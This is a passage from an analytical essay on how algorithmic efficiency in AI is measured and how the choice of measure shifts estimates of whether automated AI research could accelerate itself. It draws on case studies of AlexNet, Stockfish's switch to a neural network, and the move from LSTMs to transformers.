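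In Olsson's theory, exhaustion of the old pool prompts breakthroughs. This can explain the invented history above only if new paradigms also take increasing effort to find, relative to what they yield. If each paradigm gave way to the next at the same value of A/a, and each raised a by the same factor, A/a would stay within a fixed range. Difficulty would then stop growing in the long run, β would drop out of the law, and rising effort would have produced ever faster growth instead of a steady 0.7 a year.

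The opposite view is implicit in Evenson and Kislev's model of plant breeding, where basic knowledge advances at its own rate and more applied research doesn't speed it up. For AI, the equivalent would be a breakthrough that depends on an outside field, or on experiments that take years regardless of how many researchers there are.

The historical data can't settle the matter, because effort and a both grew at constant rates and any split of the 0.3 fits equally well. Useful evidence would come from a field where research effort sped up or slowed down sharply, new methods had time to respond, and there were enough paradigm changes to compare. Most fields have had only a few.

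## Measuring efficiency when a new method does what the old one could not

All four versions of the equation assume that A is measurable before and after the new method arrives. But A is a saving in computing power at a given level of performance, and two methods rarely differ by the same factor at every level. Sometimes the new method also reaches levels the old one could not.

Suppose an old method scores 70 on a test with 100 units of computing power and 80 with 10,000, but can't score 90 with any amount. A new method scores 70 with 50 units, 80 with 500 and 90 with 5,000.

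| Score | Old method | New method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 50 | 2× |
| 80 | 10,000 | 500 | 20× |
| 90 | never | 5,000 | undefined |

Each row is correct, but the rows give different values of r. If the switch took five years and research effort grew 50% a year, its logarithm rose by 5 × 0.405 = 2.03. The ratio estimate is then ln 2/2.03 = 0.34 at a score of 70 and ln 20/2.03 = 1.48 at a score of 80. The two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

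The saving varies because the two methods respond differently to extra computing power. Between 70 and 80, each tenfold increase adds 5 points for the old method and 10 for the new one. If both scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, the saving at score s is

2 × 10^((s − 70)/10)

Raising the reference score by one point raises the measured gain by 26%. Below a score of about 67, the old method is more efficient, and at 60 it is five times as efficient. Someone who tried the new method only on small runs would have rejected it.

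Erdil and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, too, a better algorithm can save more on large problems than on small ones. For example, replacing a procedure that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand and about 50,000 when n is a million.

### Fixed levels and moving ones

The simplest remedy is to choose a level of performance and keep it fixed, as OpenAI did in its study of image classifiers. For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Matching means predicting text equally well after pretraining, the main phase of training.

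Measuring efficiency at a fixed level compares methods at the same performance, but that level becomes less relevant as the field advances. In the example, a researcher who chose a score of 70 would record a 2× gain and miss the new method's main advantage, which is that it can do what the old one could not. The GPT-2 figure likewise leaves out what later models can do that GPT-2 could not.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) show that measured efficiency gains can vary widely between capability levels. They grouped language models into narrow bands of overall capability and tracked the least computing power anyone had used to train a model in each band. That minimum fell 2-fold a year in some bands and 400-fold a year in another, with a median of about 10-fold.

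Much of that spread is probably noise, because each band held only 6 to 12 models. Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable. They note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that pace over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240-million-fold. Still, a forecaster who relied on a single band could get almost any value of r.

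Another remedy is to measure the saving at the frontier, the best performance anyone had reached before the new method. In the example this is 80, where the saving is 20×. Developers care most about the frontier, but the first system to reach a new level has no predecessor to compare it with, so the saving at 80 leaves out whatever the new method adds by reaching 90.

The frontier also moves, which can create a false trend. If researchers compare the same two methods but raise the reference score from 70 to 80, the measured gain grows tenfold. On a graph of efficiency, this would look like a new burst of progress.

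### Linking short comparisons

Price statisticians face a similar problem, because the goods people buy change over time. One solution is to compare the price of each product with that of its successor while both are on sale, then multiply the price ratios together.

Suppose a third method needs 400 units to score 80 and 1,000 to score 90. The second method is 20× as efficient as the first at a score of 80, and the third is 5× as efficient as the second at 90, so multiplying the two gains gives 100×. Comparing the first and third methods directly gives 25× at 80 and no figure at 90. Chaining therefore gives an overall figure of 100×, even though no single task takes 100 times fewer units.

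The result also depends on the score at which researchers compare each pair of methods. If they compare the first pair at 70 and the second at 80, the chain gives 2 × 1.25 = 2.5×. The two chains use the same three methods but differ by a factor of 40. Chaining also needs some overlap, so it fails if the new method's worst score is above the old method's best.

The economist William Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994) avoids the problem by studying lighting. Lamps changed completely over two centuries, but people used them all for illumination, so every technology can be measured in the same unit. Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) presents his series as lumen-hours of light per hour of labour, from 1800 to 1992.

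Nordhaus compared his "true" price of light with a traditional price index and found that the index had overstated price growth, and so understated output growth, by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. That is an error of 3.6% to 3.9% a year over 192 years. If research on lighting had grown by 5% a year, the error would have lowered the ratio estimate of r by 0.7 to 0.8. Nobody knows how fast that research actually grew, since Bloom and colleagues gave up trying to construct the series.

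AI has no agreed unit of output comparable to the lumen-hour for light. There is therefore no standard way to measure whether, or by how much, a chatbot that solves a mathematics problem supplies more than an earlier one that completed a sentence.

### Counting a gain as extra training

If researchers lack a common unit for performance, they can use computing power as the unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this for improvements that developers add after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They define the compute-equivalent gain as follows:

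1. Train a model with computing power C and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform that well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One case Davidson and colleagues examine is a technique for school mathematics problems, in which a model writes 100 solutions and a second model picks the most promising. Using this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) beat one with 175 billion that did not use it. The larger model took about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the technique's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Many of their figures are lower bounds like this one, because they ran no experiments and relied on models that others had already trained.

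The third step is the weak one because it assumes that the old method could eventually match the new performance. In the example with three scores, extending the old method's straight line to a score of 90 implies that it would need 1,000,000 units, which makes the new method's gain 200×. But the old method never reaches 90, so the 200× compares the new method with a system that nobody could build.

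Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a Google model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. They estimated a gain of about 5 on GSM8k, a set of school word problems. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a small model with the extra training beat one with 67 times as many parameters, and extending a straight line gave a gain of 1,700. When the model also answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, the estimates rose to 6 for GSM8k and 1,200,000 for MATH. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is wrong.

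Gains also depend on the task. The training that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT follow instructions improved performance on instruction-following tests as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in computing power would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. Any overall figure depends on how the researcher weights the tests.

The unit also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. The technique with 100 solutions uses about 200 times as much compute per answer. This matters for self-sustaining acceleration because the r > 1 condition concerns how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. An improvement equivalent to 26 times as much training could still reduce the amount of research the chips support if the better answers didn't make up for having 1/200 as many.

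### One scale for every model

Ho and colleagues try to avoid picking a test at all. Their method, which Epoch AI also uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. They assume that each model m has a capability C_m and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, and that the score is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2.5 would score 27% and 73%. A model at 4 would score 98%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish it from a better one, and comparing them would require a harder benchmark.

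A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, like the overlaps in a price chain. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so they set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. The ECI applies the same approach to updated data with different units.

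To get from capability to efficiency, they need to know how much capability extra computing power buys. They write

C_m = k ln T + b

where T is the computing power used for training and b (no longer a benchmark) represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

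The uncertainty in k makes this figure very rough. Estimates using k from a single family range from 4-fold to 20-fold a year, or from 1-fold to 50-fold with statistical error included. Ho and colleagues can't explain why the newest family, Llama 3.1, gives such a low k, which implies a high rate. When they estimated k from all models together, the rate fell to 2.7-fold, but they expect that method to understate progress because larger models also tend to have better algorithms.

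The single scale has its own weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models scored better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so one number can't fully describe them. The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each ability counts, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. If a new paradigm mostly improves reasoning, the measured gain will depend on how many of the benchmarks test reasoning. A faster rise in the index, such as the one since 2024, needn't mean A is rising faster, since developers may simply have used more computing power.

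### When an algorithm acts like more chips

Let F(S, t) be the computing power needed to reach performance S with the methods available at time t. Each remedy estimates how fast F falls, but at different values of S. They are certain to agree only if the rate doesn't depend on S, which requires

F(S, t) = f(S)/A(t)

Performance must depend only on the product A × T, so that a tenfold better algorithm has the same effect as ten times as many chips for a training run of any size. This is called the scale-free assumption. The Jones law requires something like it because the law contains a single A. Erdil and colleagues relied on a version of it for the chess engine Stockfish, treating every 99 points of playing strength as a doubling of speed, however strong the engine already was.

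Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what happens if the assumption fails. Instead of capability equal to A × T, suppose it is

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, the two formulas give:

| A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

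In the second case, automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making models better, however many algorithms they invented.

Past data could hide this completely. Suppose A was above T throughout the period, so that capability was T². A researcher who assumed the simple formula would calculate A as C/T and get T. Cunningham and colleagues cite 4-fold to 5-fold annual growth in training computation and assume that research effort triples each year. The ratio estimate of r would then be between ln 4/ln 3 and ln 5/ln 3, or about 1.3 to 1.5, even though better algorithms had contributed nothing at the margin.

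The real situation is presumably less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the simple formula wrong because Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at large scales than at small ones. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate of progress doesn't depend on scale because they lack the data to test this, and they acknowledge that a new method might raise k instead of b. A higher k makes the gain larger for bigger training runs, as in the example with scores of 70, 80 and 90.

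Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their training runs kept growing. If the number of chips stopped rising, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid progress might then still be possible with a fixed number of chips. Past data are weak evidence of how easy such algorithms would be to find, because the largest laboratories had little reason to look for them.

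### The same effort, several values of r

Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, which gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The table keeps their growth rate for effort but replaces their growth rate for efficiency with other figures that they or Ho and colleagues report.

| How efficiency is measured | Yearly gain | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5× | 0.37 |
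| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pretraining to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 0.85 |
| Pretraining, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3× | 1.00 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| One scale for all benchmarks | 6× | 1.63 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10× | 2.10 |

The rows cover different years, so some of the differences may be real changes in the pace of progress. But the choice of measure alone could move r across the range people argue about.

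It could also reverse a conclusion. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, r is multiplied by two other quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. With r = 1, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, so they conclude that self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet. That estimate is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much Claude helped them. With r = 2.1 and everything else unchanged, the requirement would be about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

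That reversal would be smaller if the 10× figure came from a low estimate of k, because with a low k a given gain in efficiency produces less capability, which reduces another term in the product. If the figure is higher because it counts improvements made after pretraining, no other term falls to offset it.

Splicing two measures together would be worse. Someone who used the 3× figure for earlier years and the 10× figure for recent ones would find that r had risen from 1 to 2.1 while research effort grew at a constant rate. This would look like a new regime with better returns, but the cause could be that the second measure counts more kinds of improvement.

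## Image recognition in 2012 and chess in 2020

Records cover the switch from hand-built methods to neural networks in both image recognition and computer chess. Image recognition changed completely in 2012, but nobody measured its efficiency before the switch. Chess changed less in 2020, and Stockfish's developers had been logging their tests for years.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

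ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that people sorted into categories by hand. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed every year to classify images from a subset of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The table combines results from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), with later results from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

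| Year | Winning error rate | Yearly fall in error | Teams | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 11 | hand-built features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 4 | hand-built features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 6 | neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 24 | neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 36 | neural network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | – | neural network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% | – | neural network |

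A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 first turned each image into a list of features that researchers had designed, such as a description of the edges around a point. A fairly simple classifier then learned from the labels how to weigh those features. The 2012 winner learned the features as well, starting from the raw colour values of the pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes this network, later named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. It had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of the image. The best entry with hand-designed features that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

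Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy cut that network's error rate by more than half with modern techniques, using no extra data or computing power, so some of the improvement had been possible for decades. But training AlexNet, a network large enough for ImageNet, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustained 10 billion operations a second would have needed a year and a half, and one that sustained a trillion would have needed five and a half days. Graphics processors reach such speeds by doing many simple operations at once, which suits a network that applies the same filter all over an image, and AlexNet's developers wrote an efficient program to train it on them. Convolutional networks thus resembled Evenson and Kislev's abandoned plant populations, which become worth searching again when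 trials get cheaper.

### Was 2012 a break in the trend?

The research group AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump of more than ten years. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, so the trend predicted 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet beat that by 7 points, or about 3 years of progress. The jump equals 4 years on a logarithmic scale and 6 years if progress is measured by the inverse of the error rate.

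These figures depend on a trend drawn through two points. If the 2010 winner had scored 27% instead of 28.2%, the inverse measure would have given about 12 years, and the study would have reported a break. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is entirely ambiguous. The finding is therefore weak evidence against a change of regime.

The years after 2012 are more informative because the error rate kept falling faster than it had before AlexNet, which a one-time gain alone would not cause. But the number of teams rose from 6 to 36 in two years, and researchers were using far more computing power. If λ is 1, six times the effort makes progress six times as fast, even if the pool of ideas doesn't change. The competition results don't separate these causes, so we need measurements of efficiency.

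### Efficiency gains after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated the 44-fold saving in computing power between 2012 and 2019. They took public versions of later networks, retrained most of them, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They credit the saving to several ideas that built on one another, including sparser connections, better normalisation of the signals inside the network, shortcuts between layers, and automated searches for good designs.

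Their average is a halving every 16 months, but the individual results suggest how the pace changed. The third column below is the logarithmic growth rate since the previous row, with time measured in whole years.

| Network | Efficiency (AlexNet = 1) | Growth per year | Growth per year if AlexNet had trained for less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 4.3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
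| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 21 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNet, 2019 | 44 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The third column is fragile evidence of a reset. It shows fast growth at first and then a decline, even though effort was rising. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, although it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold and the first decline would disappear, as the last column shows. The second decline would disappear if EfficientNet were 1.4 times as efficient as measured. Hernandez and Brown often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 just by adjusting how quickly it learned at different stages of training.

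They also found that the computing power needed to *run* a network at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, or by half every 15 months. The r > 1 condition concerns the computing power needed for running, which fell about as fast as that needed for training, at least for this task.

Hernandez and Brown did not try to measure how much AlexNet itself improved efficiency. They used AlexNet as their baseline because no earlier system had reached its accuracy, so their 44-fold figure covers only gains made within the new paradigm. They suspect that the first system to reach a new capability often represents a 100-fold or greater gain in efficiency, but this is a judgement.

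### A faster estimate with a constant pace built in

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published results for image classifiers instead of choosing a single level of accuracy. In the formula, accuracy depends on computing power, the amount of training data and the year. Multiplying computing power by e (about 2.7) raises a network's effective computing budget by 0.154, and one year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159, so a year of progress is worth about 2.8 times as much computing power. After refitting the formula on resampled data, they estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

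Part of the difference from 16 months comes from the accuracy level, since AlexNet's is easy to reach by later standards. According to the fitted formula, the computing power needed to classify 60% of images correctly on the first guess halves every 7.7 months, and for 88% it halves every 0.7 months. Hernandez and Brown, however, found almost the same pace at AlexNet's accuracy as at that of a stronger network from 2015.

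The formula gives every year the same amount of algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too few models, mostly from later years, to estimate a separate figure for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to better algorithms, but only about 25% of the improvement between some later pairs of models. Since the formula fixes the pace of algorithmic progress, that drop reflects how much more computing power and data developers used later, and is not evidence that ideas were running out.

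### What Epoch's estimate for computer vision covers

Erdil and colleagues used the nine-month figure to estimate an r of 1.44 for computer vision. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers that a research database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning", meaning methods that use neural networks with many layers.

The efficiency data run from 2012 to 2022, so both halves of the ratio start with AlexNet. If efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and the estimated ratio is 1.45, the number of authors grew by about 0.64 a year, or nearly 600-fold in ten years. Computer vision as a whole surely didn't grow that much. Many of the new authors must have been vision researchers who had given up hand-built features, but they are counted as additional effort. If relevant effort had grown by 40% a year instead, the same efficiency data would give an r of about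 2.7.

Starting with a new paradigm may also push the estimate up, as a reset does. Suppose the true r is 1, with λ and β both 1, and efficiency starts out growing at three times its steady rate. With effort growing as fast as it did here, the ratio estimate over ten years is 1.17. If efficiency starts out growing at ten times its steady rate, the estimate is 1.36. The fast start doesn't raise the estimate more because the rapid growth in authors soon outweighs it.

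Erdil and colleagues' 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42 is also too narrow, because they treated the nine-month halving time as a single exact observation. With the same count of authors, a halving time of 4 months would give a ratio estimate of 3.3, and one of 25 months would give 0.5.

So 1.44 is an estimate of returns within deep learning for images, measured from the beginning. It leaves out both the efficiency gained by switching in 2012 and the years of work on hand-built features that the field abandoned. It also doesn't show how often research effort produces a new paradigm. The record isn't entirely uniform, because developers brought the transformer into image recognition near its end.

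### How to classify the 2012 switch

A level jump alone does not fit the evidence well. If AlexNet raised A 100-fold, as Hernandez and Brown's guess would allow, and left a (the efficiency at which a paradigm's improvements begin) unchanged, then under Erdil and colleagues' central β of 0.985 for vision, efficiency growth would have fallen to about a ninetieth of its earlier pace. Six times as many teams could not have made up for that unless λ was well above 2, yet the error rate fell faster than before. The pool of improvements must therefore have grown too, unless β was far below the central estimate. β could have been that low, since its 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 4.05.

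We can't be sure whether the switch to neural networks was a reset or a raised ceiling, because we don't know where hand-built features would have stopped. Their error rate stalled near 26%, and neural networks later reached 2.25%, which looks like a raised ceiling. But the stall lasted only a year, and most teams left the old methods right afterwards. Fisher vectors, one of the main hand-built techniques, still did well in the competition until at least 2014. Christensen's disk-drive makers also got further with old components than their rivals thought possible.

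A raised ceiling is still the best description of 2012, because the two methods ended at such different levels of performance. Whether the exponents changed is unknown and will probably remain so, because two annual results from before the switch, with no measure of efficiency, are not enough to estimate r for hand-built methods.

### Stockfish's switch to a neural network

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated the score from chess concepts that experts had written down and developers had tuned by testing. Version 12 instead used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). The Stockfish developers say they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions, and that programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, used the idea first. A move changes the position of only a few pieces, so the program can update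 part of its previous calculation without starting again. The network can therefore run on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that AlexNet needed.

The developers kept the search method. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new engine examined about half as many positions per second but was about 100 Elo points stronger. A lead of 100 points on the Elo rating scale means an expected score of about 64%. In Erdil and colleagues' conversion, doubling an engine's speed adds 99 points, so the switch was equivalent to giving the old engine twice the computing power. Since halving the speed lowers the rating by about 99 points, the network's better evaluation of positions added nearly 200. Doggers reports a larger gain of 130 points between versions 11 and 12 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, which includes other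 improvements and is equivalent to 2.5 times the computing power.

### How the fitted model handles the jump

Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day. They estimated β at 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and λ at 0.392 (standard error 0.079). The resulting r of 0.825 is just over one standard error below 1, so Epoch AI calls it weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI still gives it more weight than the vision estimate because the data are better.

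If shocks followed a normal distribution, a sudden doubling of efficiency would be nearly impossible, and a single one could distort the exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a wider family of distributions that allows occasional very large gains. The parameter α controls how common these gains are. At α = 2 the shocks are normally distributed, and at lower values large gains become more frequent.

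In this model, the arrival of NNUE was a lucky draw from the same distribution that produced every small improvement. It raised A, which made later progress harder, but it didn't change the exponents. The model therefore assumes that the switch to NNUE was a jump in the level of A, so fitting the model can't test whether it was.

The 100-point Elo jump from NNUE explains only part of the gap between the fitted r of 0.825 and the ratio estimate of 2.4. The Stockfish developers report a gain of about 80 Elo a year over the five years to 2021. That is 0.56 a year in logarithmic efficiency, which agrees with the 55% used in the ratio estimate. Without the jump, the average gain is 60 Elo a year, and the ratio estimate falls to about 1.8.

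The rest comes from how slowly chess approaches steady growth. In the Jones law, a small deviation from the steady growth rate shrinks at a rate of λ g_I, here 0.392 × 0.23 = 0.09 a year, so half of it remains after nearly eight years. Stockfish's record covers only about a decade, so dividing the growth rates was unlikely to work even without a jump.

### Could anyone have forecast it?

To check whether effort affects progress, Erdil and colleagues fitted two versions of the model to the first 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. In one version λ was free, and in the other it was fixed at zero, so that effort had no effect. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version with λ free, which they regard as only a slight advantage.

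The 80% split was chosen so that the 2020 jump fell in the training data. With an earlier split, both versions settled on α close to 2, because nothing in the training data looked like a jump. The test then favored whichever version happened to have the slightly lower α, because it assigned the NNUE jump a higher likelihood. That result showed nothing about research effort. The 80% split was reasonable for testing λ, but it means the test doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the jump.

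A forecaster with the same model and data in 2019 would have given a doubling of efficiency almost no chance, while one today would allow for it but have only a single event from which to estimate how often it happens. If jumps arrive at random and one occurred in ten years, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one every two years to one every 400. Jumps like the one in 2020 are rather uncommon even in Erdil and colleagues' simulations of the fitted model.

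NNUE was developed for shogi, and Stockfish's count of tests, the measure of effort, leaves out that work. The model therefore treats the jump as a result of chess testing, as if more tests would have brought it sooner. Stockfish's developers were in a position closer to that of Evenson and Kislev's plant breeders, who benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. If outside discoveries produce most jumps, extra effort inside a field may speed up small improvements without making large ones more frequent.

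Effort may also respond to progress, since volunteers may donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues mention this problem but found no good way to correct for it.

### Progress after 2020

If NNUE was a pure level jump that doubled A, and effort was steady, the fitted β of 0.476 implies that growth should have dropped to 72% of its earlier pace, from 60 Elo a year to about 43.

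Stockfish did better than that. Its developers retrained the network on billions of positions for version 13, which they said was at least 35 points stronger than version 12. Version 14 followed what they called two major steps forward in defining and training the network. It won four times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 13, but they didn't state the gain in Elo. They put version 14.1, which had a more advanced network, about 17 points ahead of version 14. The two stated gains add up to at least 52 points in roughly the first year, and with version 14's gain included, the pace was probably at or above the earlier 60.

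These figures may also understate the later gains in efficiency, because they rely on a fixed conversion from Elo to speed. Draws become very common when both players are this strong, so a better engine has fewer chances to win. Version 14.1 won three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 14, but gained only 17 Elo points.

The 2020 switch looks like a level jump plus a reset of about the same size. A doubled, and a seems to have at least doubled too, so growth didn't fall. The switch also gave developers a network to redesign and retrain, which hand-written evaluation didn't have. There is no sign yet of a lasting change in the exponents, but one year of release notes would be unlikely to show one, and Erdil and colleagues did not fit the years before and after 2020 separately.

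If a did rise, the single fit would underestimate β, because a renewed pool sustained the pace after 2020. The true β within each method would be higher than 0.476, and r within either method would be below 0.825.

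## The transformer as a one-time gain or faster progress

Until the transformer arrived in 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. Papers on both kinds report results on the same few test texts, which makes it possible to compare efficiency before and after the switch, unlike in image recognition.

### What the transformer changed

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The most common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses gates to control what enters and leaves the summary. Each step needs the summary from the step before, so a computer must process a 1,000-token passage in 1,000 successive steps, however many chips it has.

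Each layer of a transformer uses a mechanism called attention, through which every position in the passage draws directly on all the earlier ones instead of on a running summary. During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can work on all 1,000 positions at once, and a network with 12 layers needs only about 12 successive rounds. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but developers can spread it over many more chips and finish sooner, which made much larger training runs practical. Algorithmic efficiency is measured by counting operations, so it doesn't include the time saved.

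The other change does affect the count of operations. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls as developers use more computing power for training. It seems to fall faster for transformers than for LSTMs, and most of the argument about the transformer depends on how much faster.

### The average pace from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results on two sets of Wikipedia text and a third collection called the Penn Treebank. They had enough information to use 231 models. They compared about 90 formulas by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Leaving aside some constants for each test, the formula they chose is

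loss = a N^(−p) e^(−ut) + b D^(−q) e^(−vt)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the year. The loss falls with t because t stands for better algorithms and better data, which the formula doesn't separate.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed loss, the required N falls at a rate of u/p a year and the required D at v/q, so efficiency grows at u/p + v/q. The central estimates are u = 0.004, p = 0.068, v = 0.036 and q = 0.040, which give 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year. Neither u nor v alone is clearly different from zero, but their estimates move in opposite directions across resampled data, so the estimate of their combined effect is more precise.

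Epoch AI's halving time of about 8 months comes from this formula. The median is 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3-fold. Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that updated data widen the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho also accepts an objection from Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper on compute bottlenecks. The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good software in a given year, although some clearly have better methods than others. If the better laboratories also train larger models, the estimate is biased, and Ho says the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

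Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting the rate differ before and after the start of a given year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the others. They conclude that this isn't strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test is too weak to rule out a smaller one. The 2017 cutoff is also a little early for the transformer. The first decoder-only transformer in their data, the type that most large language models now use, dates from 2018, so a break that it caused should be at least as visible at the 2018 cutoff.

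A separate calculation assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a constant percentage, with a best estimate of 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with computing power, a recurrent network would need about 7.2 times as much computation to match it, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That would be worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, so on this reading the transformer was a large one-time gain. But a constant percentage gives both kinds of network the same response to scale, so the estimated gain was almost bound to be similar for small and large training runs. It was 6.6-fold for a run of 10²² operations and 7.2-fold for one a thousand times larger.

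### Rebuilding the progress in small experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. No single replacement reduced efficiency by as much as a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. Presumably an old part works worse in a new design than it did alongside other parts of its time, so one-at-a-time tests exaggerate the gains.

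At this scale, around 10¹⁵ operations, going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. For improvements they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other papers: about 3-fold from better data, about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their parts for each token. Together, these gains multiply to 76-fold. Extrapolating the trend in Ho and colleagues' data gives about 22,000-fold, so the small experiments and the added estimates leave a factor of 290 unexplained.

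To see whether scale explained the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes on the same web text, with separate tuning for each type. They assumed that no model can get its loss below 1.9 and fitted the rest to a power of the training computation C:

loss − 1.9 = m C^(−s)

The LSTM has a slope s of 0.067 and an m of 39.7, while the modern transformer has an s of 0.093 and an m of 86.2. A transformer with 2017-style components already has an s of 0.089, so most of the increase in slope came with the original design.

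### How one invention can look like steady progress

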